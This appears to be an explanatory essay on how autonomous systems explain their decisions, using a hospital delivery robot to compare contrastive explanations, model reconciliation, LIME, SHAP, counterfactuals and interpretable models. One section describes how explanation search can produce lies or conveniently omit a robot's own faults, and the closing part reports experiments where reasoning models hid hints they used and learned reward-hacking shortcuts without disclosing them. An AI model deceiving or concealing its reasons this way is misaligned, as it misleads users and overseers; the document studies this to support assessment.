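The nurse can only judge whether to override a detour if the message contains something she can check. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) describes explanations that compare the robot's plan with an alternative. In one example, a robot plans a route that takes five minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions and is somewhat intrusive. To find an alternative, it plans again with travel time limited to under five minutes. The new route takes four minutes but has 0.4 expected collisions and passes private offices. The robot reports both sets of figures and explains that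 saving a minute was not worth the additional collisions and intrusion.

Garlan's group tested this with 99 participants. Each received priorities for travel time, safety and intrusiveness, and had to decide whether the robot's plan was the best for those priorities. The robot had its own priorities, which the participants couldn't see. Its plan suited the participant in 24 of the 48 scenarios. The control group saw only the plan and its expected results, while the other group also saw the alternative and the reason for rejecting it.

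Participants who saw the comparison were 3.8 times more likely to judge the plan correctly (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12), though this figure comes from a logistic regression and so probably refers to odds rather than probabilities. They were also more confident, by 0.42 points on a five-point scale. People in the control group tended to agree with the robot even when its plan didn't suit them. This is good evidence that an explanation can help people notice a bad plan, but the benefit depended on accurate figures. If the robot had underestimated the collisions on its own route, the comparison would probably have led people to accept it.

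The best wording also depends on who reads it and how tired they are. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) present COMPASS, which models the user with a partially observable Markov decision process. It can't observe states such as the user's attention and understanding directly, so it infers them from how the user responds. COMPASS uses this estimate to choose the tone, level of detail and structure of an explanation, which a language model then writes. One of its two test cases is a building site where three robots and a human worker share jobs such as foundations and plumbing. Vázquez and colleagues also ran a study with 32 participants, which they regard as a basis for a longer one.

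COMPASS tries to maximise how likely the user is to accept an explanation and how effective it is for them. Acceptance measures plausibility, so a system that learns from it could drift towards explanations that people like. COMPASS also treats the planning software as a black box, so the language model can see the finished plan but not how the planner arrived at it.

### Before, during or after the action

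Whether a message is too long depends on when it appears. The delivery robot detects people at only four metres and could travel five in the 5 seconds the nurse needs to read the message, so a message of that length is no use for getting her out of the way. It would be reasonable if the robot were waiting at the nurses' desk.

In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger compare explanations given before, during and after an event. Before an automated car enters a situation it can't handle, it can describe the situation to the driver who is about to take control. During an emergency stop, it can only say a few words to prepare the passengers. After an accident, an engineer or a court can study a detailed account of the cause. A longer dialogue is particularly useful for "why not?" questions, because they have many possible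 answers and people may need several follow-ups to find the relevant one.

An early explanation leaves more time to act on it, but it describes an intention that may change. If the robot announces at the pharmacy that it will go past radiology, then changes its route because the corridor outside ward 6 has cleared, the nurse may wait in the wrong place. An explanation afterwards can include what happened, but it comes too late to prevent a mistaken override. So the robot could give a short warning in advance, show a few words as it turns, and keep the full account in its log.

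In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) use a delivery scenario shared by a person and a robot to calculate when to warn the person that they may need to do a task, and what form the warning should take. In their model, the warning helps the person understand the context of the task before having to do it. For example, a nurse who knows that a handover is likely can read the delivery details while the robot is still moving.

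### Explanations that resolve traffic conflicts

An explanation given in traffic can change what happens. In *Explain It for Safety*, Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues describe an autonomous car, A, that suddenly finds an obstacle in its lane. It can brake and hit the obstacle, swerve into the roadside posts, or move into the opposite lane, where another autonomous car, B, is approaching. B could make room by driving closer to the edge of the road, but the surface there is uneven and slippery, and B also aims to keep its speed.

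They use a definition of conflict from game theory. A and B are in conflict if all three of these conditions hold:

- A could achieve its goals if it also controlled B.
- B could achieve its goals if it also controlled A.
- No joint course of action achieves the goals of both.

Each car judges these conditions by what it believes, so a mistaken belief can cause a conflict. If B wrongly believes that the edge of the road is slippery, accurate information could be enough to resolve the conflict. If the edge really is slippery, the cars have to negotiate over which goals to give up, and B may have to slow down.

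Schwammberger and colleagues argue that an explanation can be a safety measure in its own right. The manufacturer of car A can't stop animals from running into the road. It could restrict where the car drives, but that would make it less useful, and better airbags may offer little further protection. The oncoming car's behaviour is one of the few things the manufacturer can still influence. Their other examples involve a cyclist about to join the road in front of a car, and a car that is blocking an emergency vehicle at a traffic light and has to persuade the cars around it to make room.

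To decide whether an explanation could help, engineers first use a hazard analysis to identify dangerous conflicts. They then model each conflict as a game, including both parties' goals and beliefs, and add an idealised explanation. If the explanation makes the desired outcome likely enough to reduce the risk to a tolerable level, they work out what the real explanation must contain, who must receive it and when. These requirements can form the basis of a safety case.

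This is a strong argument for including explanations in safety engineering, because it gives the explanation a specific task that it can fail at. But so far it rests on worked examples, which assume that the explanation always arrives and is understood. In practice, it may be missed or misunderstood. If B receives the message only nine times in ten, at least a tenth of the original risk remains. A cyclist may have only a second or two to notice a signal from an unfamiliar car and work out what it means. The message also has to be true, since B acts on it. If A wrongly reports that the edge of the road is dry, B may move over and skid.

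### Correcting the human's model

The nurse is surprised by the detour because her picture of the hospital differs from the robot's. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) base explanations on this difference. Earlier planning systems mostly justified a plan in terms of their own model, which is little help to somebody with a different one. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a soliloquy. A robot can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the plan the person expects, but that plan may be worse or impossible. Otherwise it can keep its own plan and correct the person's model, which the researchers call model reconciliation.

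A planning model contains the starting situation, the goals and the available actions, each with its preconditions, effects and cost. M_R is the robot's model, and M_H is the human's model as the robot understands it. The robot's plan, π*, has the lowest possible cost in M_R but not in M_H. To count the differences between two models, the method breaks each model M into a set of separate statements, Γ(M). The shortest complete explanation turns M_H into an updated model M′ as follows:

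minimise |Γ(M′) Δ Γ(M_H)|

subject to C(π*, M′) = C*(M′)

Δ denotes the statements that appear in one set but not the other, so the first line minimizes the number of corrections. In the second line, C(π*, M′) is the cost of the robot's plan in the updated model, and C*(M′) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. This condition requires the robot's plan to be optimal once the person has accepted the corrections. The algorithm starts from M_H and searches through possible corrections until it finds the smallest set that meets the condition.

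Suppose the nurse knows three routes from the pharmacy to ward 7. The route past ward 6 takes two minutes, the one across the courtyard takes three and the one past radiology takes four. The robot goes past radiology. Its model contains three facts that hers does not: the corridor outside ward 6 is shut for cleaning, ice has made the courtyard ramp impassable, and the east lift is out of order. If the robot mentions only the corridor, she will expect it to cross the courtyard. If it mentions the corridor and the ramp, the radiology route becomes the best one in her model too. The lift affects none of the routes, so the shortest complete explanation leaves it out.

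Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. The user's model of the robot leaves out that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a crouch, and that tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. The robot needs to explain only the first of these facts, because adding it is enough to make the plan "pick up the block, tuck, move, put down the block" optimal in the user's model.

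A short explanation like this can stop working when the user learns another true fact. If the user later discovers that Fetch must crouch before moving, but not that tucking makes it crouch, the plan will look impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning about any remaining differences between the models can't undo it. Monotonic explanations are safer but often longer.

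The method assumes that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can, and that the robot knows what the person believes. The second assumption is especially doubtful on a busy ward. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) replaces it with a dialogue in which the robot offers an explanation and learns about the person's model from their response. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, instead assign probabilities to the person's beliefs. They look for an explanation that makes the robot's decision more probable given those beliefs, while conflicting with them as little as possible. This could make explanations easier to accept, but a nurse sometimes most needs to hear the correction that conflicts most with her beliefs.

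The robot may also be the one that is wrong. The cleaners may have reopened the corridor ten minutes ago, and the nurse may have just walked through it. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the person dispute a correction, which could change the robot's model.

### How the same method can produce a lie

The formula requires the robot's plan to be optimal in the updated model, but it doesn't require the updated model to be true. Suppose the robot falsely tells the nurse that it also had to collect a blood sample from radiology. If she believes it, the radiology route becomes the best one in her model. The lie requires only one change to her model while the true explanation requires two, so without further restriction the search would choose the lie because it is shorter.

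*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) discusses robots that use false statements to explain their behavior. In one example, a search-and-rescue worker takes a complicated route through a building after an earthquake, and a teammate with the original floor plan asks why. Rubble blocks the direct route, but mentioning one pile doesn't explain the whole path, so the worker has to list all the piles. A robot allowed to say things it knows are false could sometimes give a shorter or simpler explanation, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare to a white lie.

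The lie would also score better in the utility calculation. If the message about the blood sample takes 3 seconds to read instead of 5 and prevents as many mistaken overrides, the expected loss for a new nurse falls from 9 seconds to 7. The calculation omits the risk that a nurse will push a bed towards the icy ramp because the robot didn't mention the ice.

Chakraborti and colleagues prevent such lies by requiring every correction to agree with the robot's own model. The robot may add a statement to the human's model only if the statement is in Γ(M_R), and may remove one only if it is not in Γ(M_R). The blood sample is not among the robot's goals, so the search can't add it to the human's model. Engineers can check this simple rule automatically for each explanation, but it covers only the list of corrections. A language model that rewrites the list in friendlier words could still introduce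 something false.

Like the robot's log, the corrections can repeat a sensor error. The rule also doesn't prevent the robot from choosing a convenient truth. Suppose that on another day the nurse already knows that the courtyard is closed, and the robot avoids ward 6 because the corridor is crowded and the glass doors there have been disrupting its position estimate. Either fact alone would make the radiology route optimal in her model, so the two possible explanations are equally long. The robot could always mention the crowd and never the fault without breaking the rule. Chakraborti and colleagues note that engineers can set the search to favor some corrections over others. A developer could use this to make the robot report its own faults first or last, so an assessor should ask to see the settings.

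## Explaining learned controllers after the fact

Model reconciliation works for a robot whose plans rest on separate statements, such as "the corridor outside ward 6 is shut", because the robot can pass these on one at a time. A learned controller contains no such statements. Suppose the hospital replaces the delivery robot's rule table with a neural network trained on a year of deliveries. The network's inputs are the distance to the nearest person, the error in the position estimate and a few dozen other values, and its output is a speed. An engineer can't find the reason for a slowdown by looking at the weights, but can feed the network other inputs and see how the speed changes. The common post-hoc methods are mostly procedures for choosing those inputs and summarising the results.

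### How the main methods work

The robot slowed from 1 metre per second to 0.3 while a nurse was three metres away and the glass doors had degraded its position estimate. Suppose the network has learned to slow the robot by 0.7 metres per second when either or both conditions hold. The engineer doesn't know this and wants to find out.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method that EASE used, fits a linear formula to the network's outputs for variations on the actual situation and gives the formula's coefficients as the explanation. Here there are four combinations, because the nurse is present or absent and the position estimate is poor or good. The robot slows by 0.7 in three of them and not at all in the fourth. If all four count equally, the fitted formula assigns 0.35 to the nurse and 0.35 to the position estimate. LIME usually gives more weight to variations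 that resemble the real situation. If the engineer sets a weight of 1 for the real situation, 0.5 for each variation with one change and 0.1 for the variation with two, both coefficients fall to 0.14, even though the controller and the event are the same.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between this output and the average output. Feature j receives

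Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out j. In the most common version, v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others take values drawn from the data. The second bracket is therefore what j adds to the group, and the factorials average this over all the orders in which the features could join. The values always add up to the difference between the actual and average outputs.

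For simplicity, suppose the corridor is normally empty and the position estimate normally good, so that the average slowing is practically zero. The nurse adds 0.7 if she joins first and nothing if she joins after the poor position estimate. Averaged over the two orders, the nurse and the position estimate each contribute 0.35. With two features there are only four groups to evaluate, but with thirty there are over a billion. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) notes that SHAP therefore has to rely on sampling, which still takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

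A gradient explanation shows how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. Here both gradients are zero, because moving the nurse by a centimetre would not change the robot's speed. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar situation in which the decision would have been different. The robot would have kept its normal speed if the nurse had been absent *and* the position estimate had been good.

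| Method | Result for this slowdown | A mistake the reader could easily make |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.14 each, or 0.35 each with equal weights | Without the nurse, the robot would have gone slightly faster |
| SHAP | 0.35 each | The nurse caused half of the slowing, so without her it would have halved |
| Gradient | 0 each | Neither the nurse nor the position estimate mattered |
| Counterfactual | Normal speed if both were different | It took both together to slow the robot |

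Every conclusion in the right column is false, even though the results in the middle column are all correct. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that LIME, a common version of SHAP and several gradient methods all approximate the model near one input. They differ only in how they define "near" and how they penalise errors. An assessor who reads "position estimate: 0.35" in a report therefore needs to know which method produced the number and with which settings.

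The variations themselves can also be a problem. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that methods which remove a feature have to put something in its place, and the result may be unlike anything in the training data. To calculate a SHAP value for the delivery robot, software might combine "nearest person: one metre" with "people in view: none". The network has never had to handle this combination, so its output is more or less arbitrary, but it still affects the explanation. Madsen and colleagues also object to gradients, because people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent or very different, and a gradient covers only tiny changes.

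In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) find that LIME and local Shapley values cannot reliably identify the features that matter to a decision, even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact.

### EARL: counterfactuals for a bike-sharing controller

Many self-adaptive systems use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn the most. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present EARL, a software library that generates counterfactual explanations for controllers trained this way. They tested it on a five-station simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The controller reads 38 values, including the number of bikes at the stations, the weather and the type of day. At each step it chooses a station to take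 bikes from, a station to send them to and how many to move, up to ten. It loses 100 points for each bike a station is short and 0.01 for each bike it moves, so it learned to move bikes from stations with many returns to stations that run short.

EARL offers four methods for explaining a decision by finding another state in which the controller would have done something else. GANterfactual-RL trains two neural networks on recorded data, one to alter states and the other to distinguish the altered states from real ones. RACCER uses a tree of possible actions to search through the states that the simulation can reach. It gives priority to states that are few actions away, that the controller would be likely to reach, and that do not depend too much on chance. RACCER-Advance replaces the tree with a faster evolutionary search for future changes that would lead to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind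 uses the same kind of search to find past changes that would have led to a different decision.

Gajcin and colleagues explained 100 of the 306 states that came up, choosing those where the best and worst actions differed most.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with an explanation | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training beforehand | 50,000 seconds | None | None | None |
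| Time per explanation | 0.00073 seconds | 191.2 seconds | 34.8 seconds | 70.7 seconds |
| "Plausible" counterfactuals | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed, on average | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |

Only GANterfactual-RL is fast enough to explain a decision while somebody waits, but 18 per cent of its counterfactuals are impossible. The RACCER methods avoid this by drawing their states from the simulation. Relying on a simulation is also a drawback for a self-explaining robot, because the search has to return to an earlier state and try other actions. Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function to the simulation to allow this. A robot working in a hospital can't return the hospital to an earlier state, so it would need to carry a simulation of it, and its explanations would be wrong wherever the simulation was wrong.

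Gajcin and colleagues use "plausible" to mean only that a state is realistic, not that the explanation seems right to a person. They check that no station holds more bikes than its capacity, lends more than its capacity or has a shortage as large as its capacity. A generated state could pass all three checks even if half the city's bikes were missing.

The 99 per cent coverage is less impressive than it looks, because any change of action counts. A state in which the controller would have moved six bikes instead of seven qualifies as a counterfactual, although a manager probably wanted to know why it sent any bikes at all. The counterfactuals also change many features at once, about 12 of the 38 even with RACCER and about 26 with GANterfactual-RL, so the manager still doesn't know which changes made the difference.

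The measures also do not capture whether slightly different starting states would receive similar explanations. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations are useful to anyone. EARL makes it much easier to compare methods on a realistic controller, but these results could not serve in a safety case as evidence that the explanations identify the real causes of the controller's decisions.

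### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether the recipient of an explanation learns anything about a model beyond its decision. They treat the model as a function from inputs to an output, and start with all the functions it could be, given what the recipient already knows. F_predict is the set of these functions that give the observed output for the observed input. F_explain is the subset of F_predict that would also have received the same explanation. If the functions in F_explain can still behave in practically any way on other inputs, the recipient has learned very little from the explanation.

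Both sets are usually infinite, so counting their members doesn't help. Instead, Günther and colleagues measure how flexible each set is, using a quantity called Rademacher complexity. Choose n inputs at random and toss a coin for each one to label it +1 or −1. Find the function in the set that matches these labels best, note how well it does, and average the result over many repetitions. A set that can match almost any pattern of coin tosses has a high complexity, and knowing that a controller belongs to it says almost nothing about what the controller will do. An explanation is informative if it lowers the complexity:

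Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

For example, if the recipient knows that the function is linear, its value and gradient at one point determine it. F_explain then contains only that function, which can't adjust to the coin tosses.

Now suppose the recipient knows only that the function is smooth. The delivery robot's network calculates a score and sends the robot on a detour when the score exceeds 1. Let x be the change in crowding from its present level. Two possible networks are

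f(x) = 2x

g(x) = 2x + 50x²

At the present crowding level, x = 0, both networks give a score of 0 and a gradient of 2, so the robot stays on its route and the gradient explanation is the same with either network. If crowding rises to x = 0.2, f gives 0.4 and the robot carries on, but g gives 2.4 and the robot turns round. The nurse can't work out from the explanation which network the robot is using, even though the explanation is accurate for both.

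The general proof for gradients is similar. It starts with the function in F_predict that best matches the coin tosses and changes it only within a tiny region around the explained input, so that its gradient at that input is the required one. The sampled inputs almost certainly lie outside that region, so the changed function matches the coin tosses just as well. It also belongs to F_explain, so the two sets are equally flexible.

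SHAP values are also uninformative when the model may be a decision tree of any depth, even though SHAP takes in the model's behaviour over a much larger range of inputs. The values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can match the coin tosses in tiny regions that avoid all those points, with its outputs elsewhere set to give the right average.

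Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals and for anchors, which are rules that describe a region where the model mostly makes the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope and the rate at which it changes have known limits |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
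| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | No closer input would change the decision |

Counterfactual software rarely provides the guarantee in the last row. It usually runs a local search and returns a nearby point with a different decision, but closer ones may exist. EARL's counterfactuals also lack this guarantee.

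These results already assume perfect calculations and an honest provider, so better software or a more honest provider wouldn't change them. Günther and colleagues show that if each explanation is uninformative on its own, a thousand of them together are uninformative too. They find it hard to imagine that current local methods could be suitable for auditing or for high-risk uses of AI.

The theorem also distinguishes information from faithfulness. Günther and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that repeats the model's output, which is perfectly faithful but tells the recipient nothing new.

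However, the theorem applies only to what the recipient can conclude without knowing anything more about the model. A particular network may be much better behaved than the worst function in its class, so the theorem doesn't show that every explanation of a real neural network is worthless. Günther and colleagues note that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. The measure also gives only a yes or no answer, so an explanation that counts as informative might still rule out too little to be useful in practice.

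### Adding guarantees

Some extra knowledge can restore the information. Suppose the developer proves that the second derivative of the robot's score, which measures how fast the slope changes, is never larger than 1 in size. The gradient at x = 0 predicts a score of 0.4 at x = 0.2, and the error can be at most

½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.02.

The score must lie between 0.38 and 0.42, so the robot will stay on its route. The proven limit rules out g, whose second derivative is 100. If the developer could only prove a limit of 100, the error could be as large as 2, and the score could be anything from −1.6 to 2.4. A limit must therefore be tight enough to settle the decision in question.

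Engineers can also guarantee a property of the explanation instead of limiting the whole model. Günther and colleagues call a gradient explanation locally stable if, within a stated distance of the input, it changes no faster than a stated rate. With this guarantee, gradients are informative even for a large class of complex functions.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, the same group (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by proposing that providers issue each explanation with a card stating how far the explanation holds and what the reader may conclude from it. In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman with $4,000 in her account and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a balance above $14,000 would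 be at least as good. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a complex model.

Günther and colleagues' sample card for a loan applicant comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, the applicant should save 100 marks, and this advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account; housing makes no difference, but a change of job might. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a stable region like this is informative. The region may still be too small to be useful, so the card has to give its size.

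SHAP needs a longer card because its values are easier to misread. In another example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease and looks at a plot in which the SHAP value for age rises with the patient's age. This patient's predicted risk falls with age when everything else stays the same, but the doctor could easily conclude from the plot that it rises. The plot leaves out the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which can also depend on age. The card adds two lines that show how much the prediction changes when age varies among similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to predict what the model will do.

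For the delivery robot, a card might look like this:

- Decision: slowed to 0.3 metres per second outside ward 6.
- Counterfactual: the robot would have kept its normal speed with a position error of 6 centimetres instead of 14.
- Valid for: any position error below 8 centimetres, with the nearest person more than four metres away.
- Not valid for: wet floors, or any version of the controller after 3 March.

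This would be far more useful to an assessor than the counterfactual alone, because it makes a testable claim about a range of situations. The last line is necessary because a controller that keeps learning can change within the region the card describes. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) shows how easily this could happen. It describes several models trained on 10,000 credit scores generated from a simple formula. All had low errors, but SHAP identified different features as most important in different models. Retraining the robot could likewise change its explanations without visibly changing its performance.

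Checking the region is the hard part. A developer can read it from the splits in a decision tree, but a neural network has no such splits, and tests at a few thousand points could miss a spike between them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) finds that explanations with formal guarantees are computationally hard to produce for individual decisions, and that under fairly simple assumptions even approximate versions are infeasible to compute. Guaranteed explanations of a model's overall behaviour are easier to compute but often include nearly every feature. Amoukou and Brunel instead divide the possible inputs into regions where similar features matter and explain each region.

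Günther and colleagues present the cards as a way to identify unreliable explanations, and they don't expect to make every explanation meaningful. They haven't yet tested whether people who read the cards make fewer mistakes.

### Interpretable models instead

If a provider has to prove that a model is simple before its explanations mean anything, it might be better to use a simple model in the first place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible, and disputes the common belief that these are less accurate. A black box is a model that people can't understand, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret.

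Rudin finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the inputs are a limited number of meaningful measurements. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 factors. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results helped much more, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

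Rudin's other main argument is that a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model completely would *be* the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that agrees closely may be misleading about how the model works. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the American data, so an explanation that uses race could reproduce quite well the predictions of a model that uses age and criminal history but not race. If the model is faulty, engineers have to troubleshoot the explanation as well as the model.

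An explanation can be incomplete and still be true, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. It does hold for a second model that is meant to replace the first everywhere. But "With a position error below 8 centimetres, the robot would have kept its speed" might be exactly right, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the network. The anchors and counterfactuals with guarantees in the informativeness theorem are of this kind. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that local explanations can give detailed insight into a model, and that researchers should limit their use and test them instead of abandoning them. Rudin's argument is much stronger against explanations whose limits nobody has established, and most explanations are currently in that position.

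Interpretable models are also harder to build for some tasks. The delivery robot's choice of speed depends on a few meaningful readings, so a rule table is probably good enough and not worth replacing with a neural network. Recognising a patient on a trolley from a camera image is harder to do with an interpretable model. Rudin believes that engineers can make image models at least partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports that models designed to explain themselves often perform worse and usually have to be retrained from scratch. A hospital that has bought a camera system may not be able to retrain it.

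For such models, post-hoc methods can still help engineers find faults. Adebayo (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, deliberately introduced faults and checked which ones the methods revealed. The methods could show that an image classifier was relying on the background instead of the object, but could not conclusively identify training examples with the wrong labels. Some methods gave the same explanation after part of the trained network had been reset, so those explanations could not have depended on what that part had learned. Participants in a user study failed to recognise faulty models from the explanations and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

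*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) finds that these methods often work when engineers know what to look for, but are poor at revealing a misleading pattern that nobody expected. If engineers suspect the glass doors, a map of the pixels that influenced the camera network could confirm that the doors matter. A map that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing else is wrong. The methods are therefore more useful for finding defeaters than for ruling them out.

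Another defence is that explanations help the people who use them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that human experts often can't describe how they reached a judgement, yet other people reasonably rely on their explanations. The paper also cites a study in which radiologists who worked with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. This is a good reason to offer radiologists the highlights, but it doesn't show that the highlights are faithful to how the system reached its result.

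The defence also depends on who supplies the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a provider can choose and tune these methods to make the explanations of a harmful model look harmless. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how an outside auditor could check explanations by querying a model many times and comparing the answers, and they prove limits on how many queries this takes. An assessor who can query the controller directly may do better to test its decisions instead. Running the controller at x = 0.2 is a simpler way to find out what the robot does there than interpreting the controller's gradient at 0.

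Researchers have recently applied Rudin's approach to language models, where it once seemed least likely to work. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that passes its internal state through a layer of labelled concepts before it chooses a word. The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a separately reported remainder. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In smaller test models, the penalty for adding the concepts did not grow with scale.

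This is strong evidence that a language model can be interpretable without losing much of its ability, but the guarantee covers only part of the model. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand how the rest of the network produces its concepts. A concept's label can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The calculation of how much that concept contributed to an output would be correct, but the label would leave out part of what the model was using.

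## What language-model agents say about their own actions

Engineers have to probe most learned controllers from outside, but anyone can ask a language model why it did something. Suppose the hospital puts a language-model agent in charge of its delivery robots. The agent is a language model running in a loop. Software gives it current information, such as the open deliveries and the number of people in each corridor. The model writes a command, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. One day the agent sends a robot past radiology on its way to ward 7. A nurse asks about the detour and gets a clear answer within seconds. She could easily mistake the answer for an entry from the robot's log, but the agent produced it in a very different way.

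### How a model produces an account of itself

A language model is a neural network that calculates which word (or part of a word) is likely to come next, given the text so far. It adds a word and repeats the calculation. This process produces both the command to go past radiology and the sentence "I chose radiology because the corridor outside ward 6 was full". The robot's rule table, by contrast, writes a log entry as part of applying a rule, and even SHAP runs the controller on other inputs. When the agent answers the nurse, no software reruns the decision or checks the sentence against the calculation behind the command.

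The network can draw on some of the internal values it computed when it wrote the command, so the real cause may influence its answer. But it has also learned from human writing what reasons people usually give for a detour. It may therefore give a full corridor as the reason whether or not that contributed to this detour.

Developers then train the model further with rewards. These often come from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. People's preferences can reflect only how plausible an explanation is. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) presents evidence that using reward models makes responses less faithful.

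An agent can give an account of its actions before or after it takes them, and it can also describe its internal state. Researchers need a different test for each.

| Account | Example | What would make it faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the action | "Ward 6 is crowded, so radiology will be quicker" | The model used this reasoning to choose the route |
| Explanation given afterwards | "I avoided ward 6 because it was crowded" | The crowd caused the earlier choice |
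| Report about an internal state | "I was unsure about the number of people" | The network's internal values represented that uncertainty when it chose |

Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before its command a chain of thought. It has the best chance of being faithful because it can influence the decision. The model reads it while writing the command, much as a person refers to calculations on scrap paper. However, the model also does a lot of computation before each word, so it may in effect have settled on a route before it writes any reasoning.

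An explanation given after an action can't have influenced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives a clear example of such an explanation being wrong. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is a correct method but not the one the network had used.

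### Hint experiments

Tracing a network like this is slow, so in most tests researchers plant the cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. An early version comes from Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they found that models used their reasoning to rationalise answers they had derived from superficial cues. One such cue was a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A).

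Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. Some of their six kinds of hint were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. Others were things a developer would want to know about, such as a message implying that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access.

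Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. For the more worrying hints, the figures were 20 and 29 per cent. The chains of thought that left out a hint the model had used were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions.

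Chen and colleagues trained a model on difficult problems and rewarded it only for correct answers, hoping that it would learn to rely on its reasoning and so write more of it down. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on the easier questions and 20 per cent on the harder ones. In another experiment, they trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

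In the hospital, an engineer could plant a note from the head of logistics that recommends the radiology route. If the agent switches to that route and its reasoning mentions only the crowd, an assessor knows that the reasoning left out something that changed the decision. Everything it says about the crowd might be true, but a reader would still wrongly predict what the agent will do next week, when the corridor is empty and the note is still there.

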